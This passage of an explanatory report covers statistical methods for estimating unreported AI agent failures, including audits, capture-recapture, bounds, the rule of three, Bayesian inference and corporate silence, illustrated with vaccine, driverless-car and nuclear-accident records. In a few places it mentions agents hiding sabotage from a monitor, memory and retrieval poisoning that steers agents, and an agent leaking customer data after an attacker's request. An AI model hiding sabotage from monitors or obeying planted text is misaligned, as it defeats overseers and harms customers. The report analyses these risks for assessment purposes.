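Stoner and colleagues describe a validation study of this kind as less subjective than choosing a prior, if the study has good data and a sound design. In their simulations, adding some counts known to be complete reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did. The main obstacle is access, because an outsider with only the published reports cannot randomly sample the sessions that have no report. An audit also can't find failures that leave no trace in the logs. If an agent gives a customer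 plausible but false tax advice, a reviewer who reads the session may see nothing wrong.

### Comparing overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The technique, called capture-recapture, also works with two incomplete lists of failures. Suppose customers complain about 120 unwanted deletions, a company's engineers find 80 in a separate review, and 30 appear on both lists.

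The engineers found 30 of the 120 deletions that customers complained about, or 25%. If they also found 25% of all deletions, their 80 must be a quarter of the total:

> estimated total = (size of one list × size of the other) ÷ number on both

The formula gives 120 × 80 ÷ 30, or 320 deletions. The two lists together contain 170 different deletions, so about 150 appear on neither. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 315, with a 95% interval of about 240 to 390.

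That interval allows for chance, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that both lists cover the same kind of failure over the same period. This is a problem for AI incident databases. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the AIAAIC Repository accepts "incidents and controversies", while the AI Incident Database accepts harms and near harms. A controversy with no harm or near harm could not appear on both lists, and counting it would make the estimated total too high.

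The analyst must also recognise when two records describe the same failure. If six of the 30 shared deletions went unrecognised, the overlap would fall to 24 and the estimate would rise to 400. Treating different failures as the same one would lower the estimate. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the two databases organise their data differently, which makes matching harder.

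The most doubtful assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, and the news covers 200 of them. Two databases rely on the news, and each independently picks up 100 of the 200, with 50 appearing in both. The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50, or 200, which is the number of failures in the news and leaves out the other 800.

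The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository all draw mainly on the news, according to Richards and colleagues, so a capture-recapture estimate from any two of them would probably be too low. Better statistics won't reveal a failure that has no chance of appearing on any list, such as a leaked trade secret that nobody notices.

Separate sources don't remove the problem if both favour the same failures. Suppose 100 dramatic failures each have an 80% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 dull ones each have a 5% chance. The formula gives a total of about 240 instead of the true 1,000, because most of the failures on both lists are dramatic ones.

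The estimate can also be too high. This happens if customers who complain to the company receive a refund and therefore don't post about the failure online, because the list of complaints and the list of online posts will then overlap too little.

The overlap between lists is even less informative when one list copies another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), an aviation project, planned to use capture-recapture to estimate how many accidents were missing from its own collection and two global ones. The researchers abandoned the plan because they had already imported both of the other collections into their own, so the overlap reflected that copying. They concluded that modelling the dependence between the lists could not fix this. The same problem would arise in comparing the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker, which reuses the database's reports.

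The method can be useful when the lists are suitable. Miller and colleagues cite a 2001 study that used it to estimate that VAERS captured 47% of cases of intussusception (a dangerous bowel blockage) after a rotavirus vaccine.

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incident databases. In the closest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested whether the method could count agents' actions that were missing from every log. Programs replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system. Partway through each main run, the system shut down the two services that carried the logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them did not appear in any record.

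Theodoro compared the logs with the final state of the system, which shows what the agent changed. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults such as late calls. Counting all of those as misses would give 269 of 300, which is not enough to establish the 90% target.

When Theodoro left out the final state and used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. The same outage had removed actions from both logs, so the overlap between them was a poor guide to what was missing from both. A forecaster should therefore look for a second list from a different process. For unwanted deletions, customers' requests to restore files from a backup would be a better second list than another set of logs.

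The estimate can also fail without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state didn't show. The share of correct intervals fell from about 95% to 19%, although the intervals were hardly any wider. Matching actions by their effects instead of by exact IDs reduced the share to 40% in one environment. News reports have no such IDs, and Theodoro's main results come from one test system with a known true count, so they don't show that the method would work on incident databases.

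The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add court rulings and decisions by regulators. These submissions and decisions could provide a more independent second list, as long as the OECD records where each one came from. The list would still not be fully independent of the news, since journalists report on court cases and lawyers read the news.

### Setting bounds with few assumptions

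When nothing justifies a single estimate, a forecaster can give a range based only on assumptions most people would accept. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification.

Suppose a company's agent completed a million sessions, but the company kept logs for only 400,000 of them. A full review of those logs finds 400 failures, or one per thousand sessions. Any number of the other 600,000 sessions could have failed, from none to all of them. Without further assumptions, the overall failure rate is between 0.04% and 60.04%.

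That range is too wide to be useful, but modest assumptions narrow it. If the unlogged sessions failed at most five times as often as the logged ones, they contain at most 3,000 failures, and the overall rate is at most 0.34%. If they also failed at least half as often as the logged ones, the overall rate is at least 0.07%. A reader who thinks the unlogged sessions were much riskier can raise the fivefold limit and recalculate the range.

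A single count of reports gives an upper bound on the failure rate only if we assume a minimum reporting probability. Ignoring chance variation, 12 reports in 2 million sessions imply a failure rate of at least 6 per million. If at least 1% of failures reach the record, the rate is at most 600 per million. Unlike a prior, this range doesn't imply that the middle values are more likely than the ends.

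We can sometimes tell which of two agents fails more often even when their individual failure rates are very uncertain. Suppose one agent has 5 reports per million sessions and a rival has 40. The rival fails more often unless its failures are at least eight times as likely to be reported. That large a difference in reporting is plausible if the rival's company monitors every session and the other waits for complaints, but much less plausible if both companies use the same monitoring software and have similar customers.

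In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to study whether failures are more likely to cause harm when a system is more automated. They recognise that the databases favour highly visible events. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, and they leave calculating them to future work. For everyday agent failures, so many incidents seem to be missing that the bounds might not show whether automation raises or lowers the risk that a failure causes harm.

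Bounds can also allow for dependence between overlapping lists. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which equals 1 when the lists are independent and is larger when they tend to contain the same failures. The estimated number of missing failures is proportional to the odds ratio. In the example with 120 complaints and 80 deletions found by engineers, assuming independence gave an estimate of 150 missing deletions. If the odds ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the estimate would range from 150 to 600, and the total would be between 320 and 770.

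Theodoro tried a similar calculation after seeing the results of the main test. When the odds ratio was allowed to range from 1 to 1.5, the intervals contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs. News-based databases would need a far higher limit. In the example where the news covers 200 of 1,000 failures, the odds ratio is 17. A forecaster who assumed it was at most 4 would conclude that there were at most 350 failures.

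### Allowing for reports that arrive late

A forecaster can correct recent months for late reports by using older months to see how quickly reports usually come in. Suppose that 50% of all the reports a month will ever receive arrive by the end of that month, 80% by the end of the next month, 95% a month later and the rest by the month after that. At the end of September, the record might look like this:

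| Month of failure | Reports so far | Share that has usually arrived by now | Estimated final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| July | 19 | 95% | 20 |
| August | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| September | 10 | 50% | 20 |

The corrected counts show no change in failures between June and September, although the raw count halved. September's corrected count is the least certain. Chance could easily have produced 6 or 15 reports that month instead of 10, which would have made the corrected count 12 or 30.

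The correction assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. If a new law sets a deadline for reporting, reports will arrive sooner, and a correction based on the old pattern will make recent months look worse than they are. Long delays also make the correction harder. The median delay in the combined set of AI incidents is 117 days, so an incident that began four months ago and will eventually be listed has only about an even chance of appearing by now.

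Correcting for delay gives the number of reports that will eventually arrive, not the number of failures. If only 10% of failures are ever reported, September's 20 expected reports represent about 200 failures. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) corrects for both delay and underreporting in one model. The model can estimate the pattern of delays from the record, but without some true counts it needs an informative prior to separate the failure rate from the reporting probability.

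### When reporting varies by place or severity

A single reporting probability can hide large differences between groups. Miller and colleagues estimated that, among American men aged 17 to 44 who received the 2009 swine flu vaccine, VAERS captured about 55% of Guillain-Barré cases in the armed forces but only 15% among civilians. They suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the higher figure. The military estimate is based on only five reports, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

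Differences between countries can be just as large. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* compared reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine. Eight countries reported no cases. Among the rest, the rate varied twelvefold, from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses. These rates would be a poor basis for ranking countries by how safe the vaccine was there, although some of the variation may reflect real differences in risk. Chance may also explain some of it where populations are small.

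Stoner and colleagues let the reporting probability for tuberculosis vary across 557 regions of Brazil. They used the share of patients who began treatment within a day as a sign of how well each region's health service found and recorded cases. They estimated that the reporting probability in the regions slowest to begin treatment was about two-thirds of that in the fastest.

A similar model for agents could use the share of a customer's sessions that automatic monitors check. Suppose two groups of customers each run a million sessions of similar work. The monitored group sends in 40 reports and the unmonitored group sends in 10. If the agent fails equally often in both, a failure is four times as likely to be reported in the monitored group. But the ratio isn't enough to determine either reporting probability. The probabilities could be 80% and 20%, with 50 failures in each group, or 8%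 and 2%, with 500 failures in each.

An audit of the monitored group alone could be enough to estimate the reporting probability in both groups. If it showed that reports captured 80% of failures there, the probability in the unmonitored group would be about 20%, provided the two groups have the same failure rate. If customers turn on monitoring because their work is risky, the monitored group's higher count partly reflects extra failures, and the calculation will underestimate the reporting probability in the unmonitored group.

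Severity can affect reporting rates even more than place does. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found VAERS captured 68% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Suppose a record of agent failures contains three serious ones and nine minor ones. If half of serious failures and 2% of minor ones were recorded, about six serious failures and 450 minor ones occurred. Serious failures therefore made up about 1% of all failures, compared with 25% of those in the record.

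Serious events aren't always likely to be reported, though. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme. In Hazell and Shakir's review, the median share of serious reactions that went unreported was 80% in five studies of general practice and 95% in five hospital studies. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a record of serious agent failures is nearly complete without checking who was supposed to report them and whether they did.

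### Which method suits which data?

The choice depends mostly on what the forecaster can obtain. Recent months need a correction for delay whichever method follows.

| What the forecaster has | Suitable method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, or someone willing to sample them | Audit sample | Some failures leave no trace in the logs |
| Two lists from different kinds of source, with records that can be matched | Capture-recapture | The lists favour the same failures, so the total is too low |
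| One count, and a measured reporting probability from a similar channel | Prior | The channels differ more than the forecaster thinks |
| One count, and nothing comparable | Bounds | The range is too wide to support a decision |

A small audit is usually more useful than a complex analysis of the reports alone. A buyer who can't see a developer's logs could ask the developer to check a few thousand random unflagged sessions and publish the number of failures it found and the definition of failure it used. The result can serve as a prior for later months. In the example of a million sessions, that prior would be centred near 27% and range from about 13% to 58%. It would no longer apply if the developer changed its monitoring or gave the agent a different kind of work.

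Public incident databases currently allow only very wide priors or bounds for everyday agent failures. Nobody can randomly sample the failures that never reached the news. The overlap between existing lists can't be used to estimate how many failures are missing either, because the lists depend too heavily on the same news coverage.

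## What does a record with no reported failures show?

Dividing by the reporting probability doesn't correct a count of zero, since zero divided by 10% is still zero. An agent with 30,000 sessions and no reported failures may be reliable, but it may also have been lucky, or its users may not have reported the failures they saw. Mengesha and colleagues list four problems with raw incident counts, one of which is treating missing data as an absence of harm. A forecaster can still use such a record to set an upper limit on the failure rate, and can adjust that limit for incomplete reporting.

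### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *r* of its sessions, the sessions are independent, and users report every failure. Each session goes well with probability 1 − *r*, so *n* sessions all go well with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on searching large collections of records, gives the example of a 1% rate, at which only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 records would contain no cases. After 1,000 sessions with no reported failures, a failure rate of 1% is not credible.

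The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

> (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so:

> upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 clean sessions, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Replacing the 3 with 2.3 gives the limit at 90% confidence, and replacing it with 4.6 gives the limit at 99%.

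The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but a clean record doesn't show that it is zero. An agent that fails on average once in 30,000 sessions has a 37% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a failure. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic statement of this warning.

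The same rule applies to an audit that finds nothing. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 5,000 of the 999,500 unflagged sessions. If they had found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in unflagged sessions would be 3 in 5,000, or about 600 missed failures. Since the record held 300 confirmed failures, it would have captured at least a third of all failures.

After the first failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. One failure in 30,000 sessions therefore raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the agent would need about 17,000 more sessions without another failure to bring it back down.

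### When users don't report every failure

With incomplete reporting, a clean record limits only the failure rate multiplied by the reporting probability:

> upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × reporting probability)

If users report a tenth of failures, 30,000 sessions with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If they report a hundredth, the limit is 1 in 100.

The same correction applies to automatic monitors. OpenAI's monitor had found no sabotage in tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. For ten million runs, the upper limit on the sabotage rate is 3 in 10 million if the monitor would catch every case, but 3 in 100,000 if it would catch one in a hundred. Sabotage that an agent tries to hide could easily be that hard to catch.

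When the reporting probability is uncertain, its lowest plausible values determine the upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the reporting probability is equally likely to be 50% or 1%. Putting the average of 25.5% into the formula gives a limit of about 1 in 2,550. But at that failure rate, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing no reported failures in 30,000 sessions, because if users report only 1% of failures, they would probably report none of the failures in those sessions. The chance falls to 5% only when the failure rate reaches about 1 in 130.

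Even if the forecaster gives 1% reporting only a 10% chance, the limit is about 1 in 430. It approaches 1 in 5,000, the limit for 50% reporting, only when the forecaster is more than 95% sure that reporting isn't as low as 1%.

A clean record can itself be evidence of poor reporting. Suppose tests suggest that the agent fails about once in 1,000 sessions, so 30,000 sessions should contain about 30 failures. If users reported half of them, the chance of receiving no reports would be about 1 in 3 million. If they reported 1%, it would be 74%. A forecaster who trusts the tests should conclude that users report almost nothing. (Silence from a company that chooses what to publish raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

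### How much clean operation strong claims need

To claim a failure rate below 1 in a million, a company needs three million failure-free sessions with complete reporting. Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem with aircraft software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

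Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they saw as they fixed bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little a failure-free record implies about much longer periods. If an observer has no prior knowledge of the failure rate, and a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another 10,000 is only 9%. An observer who predicts a million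 failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must, in effect, have believed the system was that reliable before the test began.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The test fleet of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate would take about 8.8 billion miles.

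By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But that calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's published figures are consistent with up to three fatal crashes.

The mileage needed also depends on the human benchmark, which in the IIHS study was about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the areas where Waymo operated. To show a lower rate than that, a fleet needs 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, 215 million with one, or 286 million with two. At its June 2026 mileage, Waymo could therefore claim a lower rate only if it had had at most one fatal crash. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the mileage provides little evidence about their safety on other roads.

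Agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. A popular agent could complete three million sessions in a few days, so incomplete reporting is usually a bigger obstacle than a shortage of sessions. If only one failure in 10,000 reaches a public database, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million would take 30 billion sessions with no entry in that database.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

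Most forecasters start with some knowledge, since developers normally test an agent before releasing it. An ordinary Bayesian update can use that knowledge, but it needs a complete prior distribution. When the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which the forecaster may have chosen for convenience.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a statement that the forecaster can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version of the method.

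Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that an assessor was 90% confident, before any road test, that a car was at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor had to show only that the car was as safe as human drivers.

The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the hundredfold target and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car much worse than a human driver would probably crash early, so miles without a crash would soon make that possibility unlikely. A car that is barely worse is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

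The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is true and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by about 2.1. Driving *n* clean miles multiplies the odds by e^(*n* × (human rate − target rate)). This factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence in the target, 476 million miles would be needed.

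The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. If it is already 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in a million sessions, it needs about 7,500 sessions without a failure instead of 30,000. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 52,000. Both figures assume complete reporting.

No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the assessor's original target, because the assessor has stated no beliefs about rates below it. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that a system looks safer than it should if an assessor reuses the worst prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, to answer another, such as what the expected rate is.

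Missing details can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when needed. As long as the record contains no failures, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes these two errors. After one failure, an analysis that ignores the distinction can suggest that enough further operation without failures will restore 95% confidence, while an analysis that includes it may find that no amount will.

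### Why agent sessions are not independent trials

The rule of three assumes that sessions fail independently. Suppose 300 customers each run 100 sessions, and a certain failure depends entirely on how a customer has configured the agent, so it happens in all of that customer's sessions or in none. The 30,000 clean sessions then count as only 300 trials, and the limit is 1 in 100. Most failures fall between this case and full independence.

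For failures that a bad update causes, each update is one trial, however many sessions follow it. Suppose a record covers ten updates and none of them caused a widespread failure. The chance that the next update causes one could still be as high as 26%. (The exact formula is needed here, because 3 ÷ *n* is accurate only for large *n*.)

A very long clean record can be less convincing than a shorter one if the trials may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an assessor could be that a failure rate was below 1 in 100. If the assessor had any doubt that the trials were independent, worst-case confidence rose at first, then declined towards zero as clean trials accumulated. An unreliable system can have a very long clean run if conditions stay favourable, as they could for an agent that handles the same easy requests every day. The longer the run, the more plausible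 this explanation becomes relative to the claim that the system is reliable.

Companies also replace the models behind their agents every few months. If a company does so every quarter, only about 7,500 of a year's 30,000 clean sessions come from the current version, and those sessions alone give an upper limit of 1 in 2,500 on the failure rate. Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest whatever a change affects.

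Users may give an agent harder tasks as they come to trust it. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 clean sessions involved difficult tasks. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 100 for those tasks, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole record. If difficult tasks grow to half of all use, the record can no longer rule out an overall failure rate of about 1 in 200.

A clean record from before anyone attacked an agent is hardly any evidence of how it would respond to an attack, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in ten million would make the agent send out customers' data. Ordinary users would be very unlikely to type it in 30,000 sessions, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers could steer an agent's later actions by planting text in its memory or in documents it retrieved.

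### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Discarding the old record at every update would waste information, because a new version usually has much in common with the last. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the record an assessor can keep. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim above. The number of clean miles the new version needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. The last column converts their results to the agent example, in which the old version completed 7,500 clean sessions:

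| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra fatality-free miles | Extra clean sessions for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | 18,500 |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many clean miles as the old one did. This is because the old version's assessment started from 90% confidence that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers, while the new version's starts only from the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version makes the problem worse. The likeliest explanation for an extremely long clean record is that the old version was almost perfect, so any doubt about whether the new one is as good matters more.

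Confidence of 99% is hard to justify when a company replaces the whole model. The new model may be worse, as GPT-5.5 was in most categories of OpenAI's replay tests. The company should first compare the old and new models on the same sessions.

Carrying evidence forward is more reasonable when the model stays the same and the change, such as a new layout for the settings page, has no plausible connection with the failure. It can also be reasonable when a separate, unchanged safeguard prevents the failure. For example, if a simple program refuses every deletion that lacks a backup, its record remains relevant after the model changes. Zhao and colleagues caution that such a safeguard may have to catch different failures in the new system.

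### What testing and design can add

A developer can fairly reply that nobody has to judge an agent on its deployment record alone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the car industry would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and Littlewood and Strigini examined several.

One source of starting confidence is the developer's history. If *n* earlier products all met a target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, the starting confidence in the examples above. This estimate requires that the new product resemble the old ones and that somebody has verified that all eight met the target, which would itself have taken long records. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good history with a long clean run gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

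Simulated sessions are another source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test setup is realistic and detects failures. Three million simulated sessions with no recorded failures support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million only if the tasks resemble real ones and the grader would have caught every failure.

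Developers can also have a second agent check the first. If the first makes a harmful mistake in one task out of 100 and the second misses one in 100 of those mistakes, only one task in 10,000 should have an uncaught harmful mistake, provided the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Pan and colleagues report the same problem among agents built on the same model. If the second agent misses a tenth of the first one's mistakes because it shares the misunderstanding behind them, about one task in 1,000 will have an uncaught harmful mistake.

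Design evidence is most useful when it shows that a failure cannot happen at all. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records, whatever its model does, so the main question is whether the access is read-only. A short clean record can help answer it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone set the permissions wrongly, and that a wrongly configured agent would delete records in one session out of 1,000. The expected failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 sessions. After 3,000 clean sessions with complete reporting, the chance of wrong permissions falls to about 0.05%, and the expected rate to about 1 in 2 million. But if a wrongly configured agent would delete records only once in 100,000 sessions, the same 3,000 sessions would barely lower the 1% chance that the permissions are wrong.

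## How should secret records be weighed?

When an organisation can keep its failures secret, a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability. How much weaker depends partly on the kind of secrecy.

State classification covers whole subjects, so officials must keep quiet about good results as well as bad ones, and often about the exposure too. For instance, the US Department of Defense normally neither confirms nor denies that nuclear weapons are present at a particular place, according to a statement reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981).

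Commercial confidentiality leaves the choice to the company, which can publish flattering figures and withhold the rest.

Confidential settlements arise only where someone has alleged a failure, so they hide the cases a forecaster needs. If ten customers bring serious claims and the company settles eight on condition of silence, the public hears of at most two. Those two may also be the weakest, because the company has most reason to settle the claims it expects to lose. A lawsuit filed before the settlement leaves a trace, as in the case that the chatbot company Character.AI settled over a teenager's suicide, but a claim settled before anyone sues may leave none.

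### How much is silence worth?

A forecaster can treat silence as evidence by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence if the system is reliable divided by the probability of silence if it is unreliable. Suppose an unreliable system would on average have had two serious failures by now, and a reliable one none. Silence is then certain for the reliable system. For the unreliable one, the number of failures that become public follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2 × reporting probability, so:

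> likelihood ratio = e^(2 × reporting probability)

| Share of serious failures that become public | Ratio in favour of reliability | Chance the system is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 50% | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 90% | 6 to 1 | 86% |

Even with complete reporting, the ratio would be only 7.4 to 1, because an unreliable system has a 14% chance of having had no failures so far. The ratio at 90% reporting would rise to 100 to 1 if the forecaster knew that an unreliable system would have had exactly two failures, but few forecasters know that much.

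As with the upper limits for a clean record, the lowest plausible reporting probability matters most. If reporting probabilities of 5% and 90% are equally likely, the ratio is only about 1.9 to 1.

To estimate the reporting probability, it helps to ask who else would see the failure and be free to talk about it. A driverless car crash in a city has witnesses, but when an AI agent corrupts a company's internal accounts, there may be no witnesses outside the company.

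### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a less charitable interpretation of companies' silence. Suppose four companies sell agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 failures per million sessions, and each knows its own rate. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average of 25. The companies with 10 and 20 would look better if they published, so they do. Buyers now assume that a silent company has a rate of 35, which gives the company with 30 a reason to publish too. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can work out its rate. Economists call this unravelling.

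Inferring a high failure rate from a company's silence works only if companies know their failure rates, can prove them and can publish them at little cost. Buyers must also realise that a company that doesn't publish its rate has a high one to hide.

Liability undermines several of these conditions. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of harm may be subject to legal discovery, which lets opponents in a lawsuit obtain a company's documents. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. The companies best placed to understand AI failures therefore have a strong reason not to document them. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them harms or incidents. A company that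 never adds these up may be telling the truth if it says it has no failure rate to publish.

Even moderate harm from publishing can stop the unravelling. Suppose the resulting lawsuits hurt a company as much as appearing to have 12 more failures per million sessions. The company with 10 failures still publishes. The company with 20 stays silent, because publishing would be as bad for it as appearing to have 32, while buyers assume that silent companies average 30. Three of the four companies stay silent, including one that is better than average.

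Secrecy laws have a similar effect. Suppose there are eight companies, two at each failure rate, and the law forbids one company in each pair from publishing its record. Of the four that may publish, those with 10 and 20 failures per million sessions do, and the other six companies stay silent. The silent companies average about 28 failures, so a buyer can no longer assume that a silent company has 40.

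A forecaster may therefore have to weigh the absence of public failures, which favours reliability, against the company's decision not to publish a total. Suppose 60% of reliable companies would publish an audited total, but only 20% of unreliable ones. An unreliable company is then twice as likely to withhold it (80%, compared with 40%). If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply. The combined evidence is about 1.8 to 1 against reliability with 5% reporting, but about 3 to 1 in favour with 90% reporting.

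### What military records contained when they opened

Declassified records let researchers compare what officials published with what they knew. In the winter of 1980–81, the US Department of Defense listed 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950. But according to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), an interview with the journalist Eric Schlosser, a 1970 report ordered by Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, covered the period from 1950 to March 1968 and counted at least 1,200 weapons that had been in a "significant" accident or incident.

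The 32 entries on the official list are events, while the 1,200 in the Sandia figure are weapons, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the list captured less than 3% of failures. For example, when a bomber slid off a runway in England in 1956 and hit a storage building, the accident damaged several weapons but added one entry to the list.

The Sandia figure also has a lower severity threshold. The department's definition of an accident requires something like a detonation, a fire, radioactive contamination, the loss of a weapon or a hazard to the public. In 1966 a nuclear warhead fell about eight feet aboard a US Navy ship and was dented. The department included this event on a list it released in 1968, but later reclassified it as a "significant incident" and left it off the list of 32. The difference in dates matters less, since all but two of the 32 accidents had happened by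 March 1968.

Comparing two official lists comes closer to measuring what was missing. Around 1968 the official list held 13 accidents, while the 1981 list has 30 up to March 1968. If both used the same definition, the older list would have captured fewer than half of the accidents. The definitions probably differed somewhat, since the later researchers applied those of their own time.

The 1981 list leaves out some accidents for reasons other than secrecy. It covers operational weapons, so it excludes accidents during nuclear tests at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, even though the department had told the press about at least two of them.

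The public also had to wait until 1977, when the Air Force first released 26 of the summaries, about nine years or more after the accidents they describe. Newspapers had covered some of the crashes at the time, but officials did not always confirm that a nuclear weapon was on board.

Secrecy can hide how severe a publicly known failure was. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified documents, published Sandia's reports on the accident, one of which the government had earlier released only with heavy cuts. One bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, except that a single switch was set to "safe". In a count of accidents, this event has the same weight as one in which a bomb burned with no nuclear material installed.

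In 2022 the archive also published a history of weapons safety by William Stevens, a former Sandia official, which it had requested in 2014. Stevens wanted the history to circulate widely among government specialists, but the Department of Energy classified even a shortened version as secret. The history describes a 1974 letter in which a Sandia vice president argued that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough to require modification or retirement. The history did not contradict the Pentagon's statement that no US weapon had ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, but it would have mattered to anyone forecasting such an explosion.

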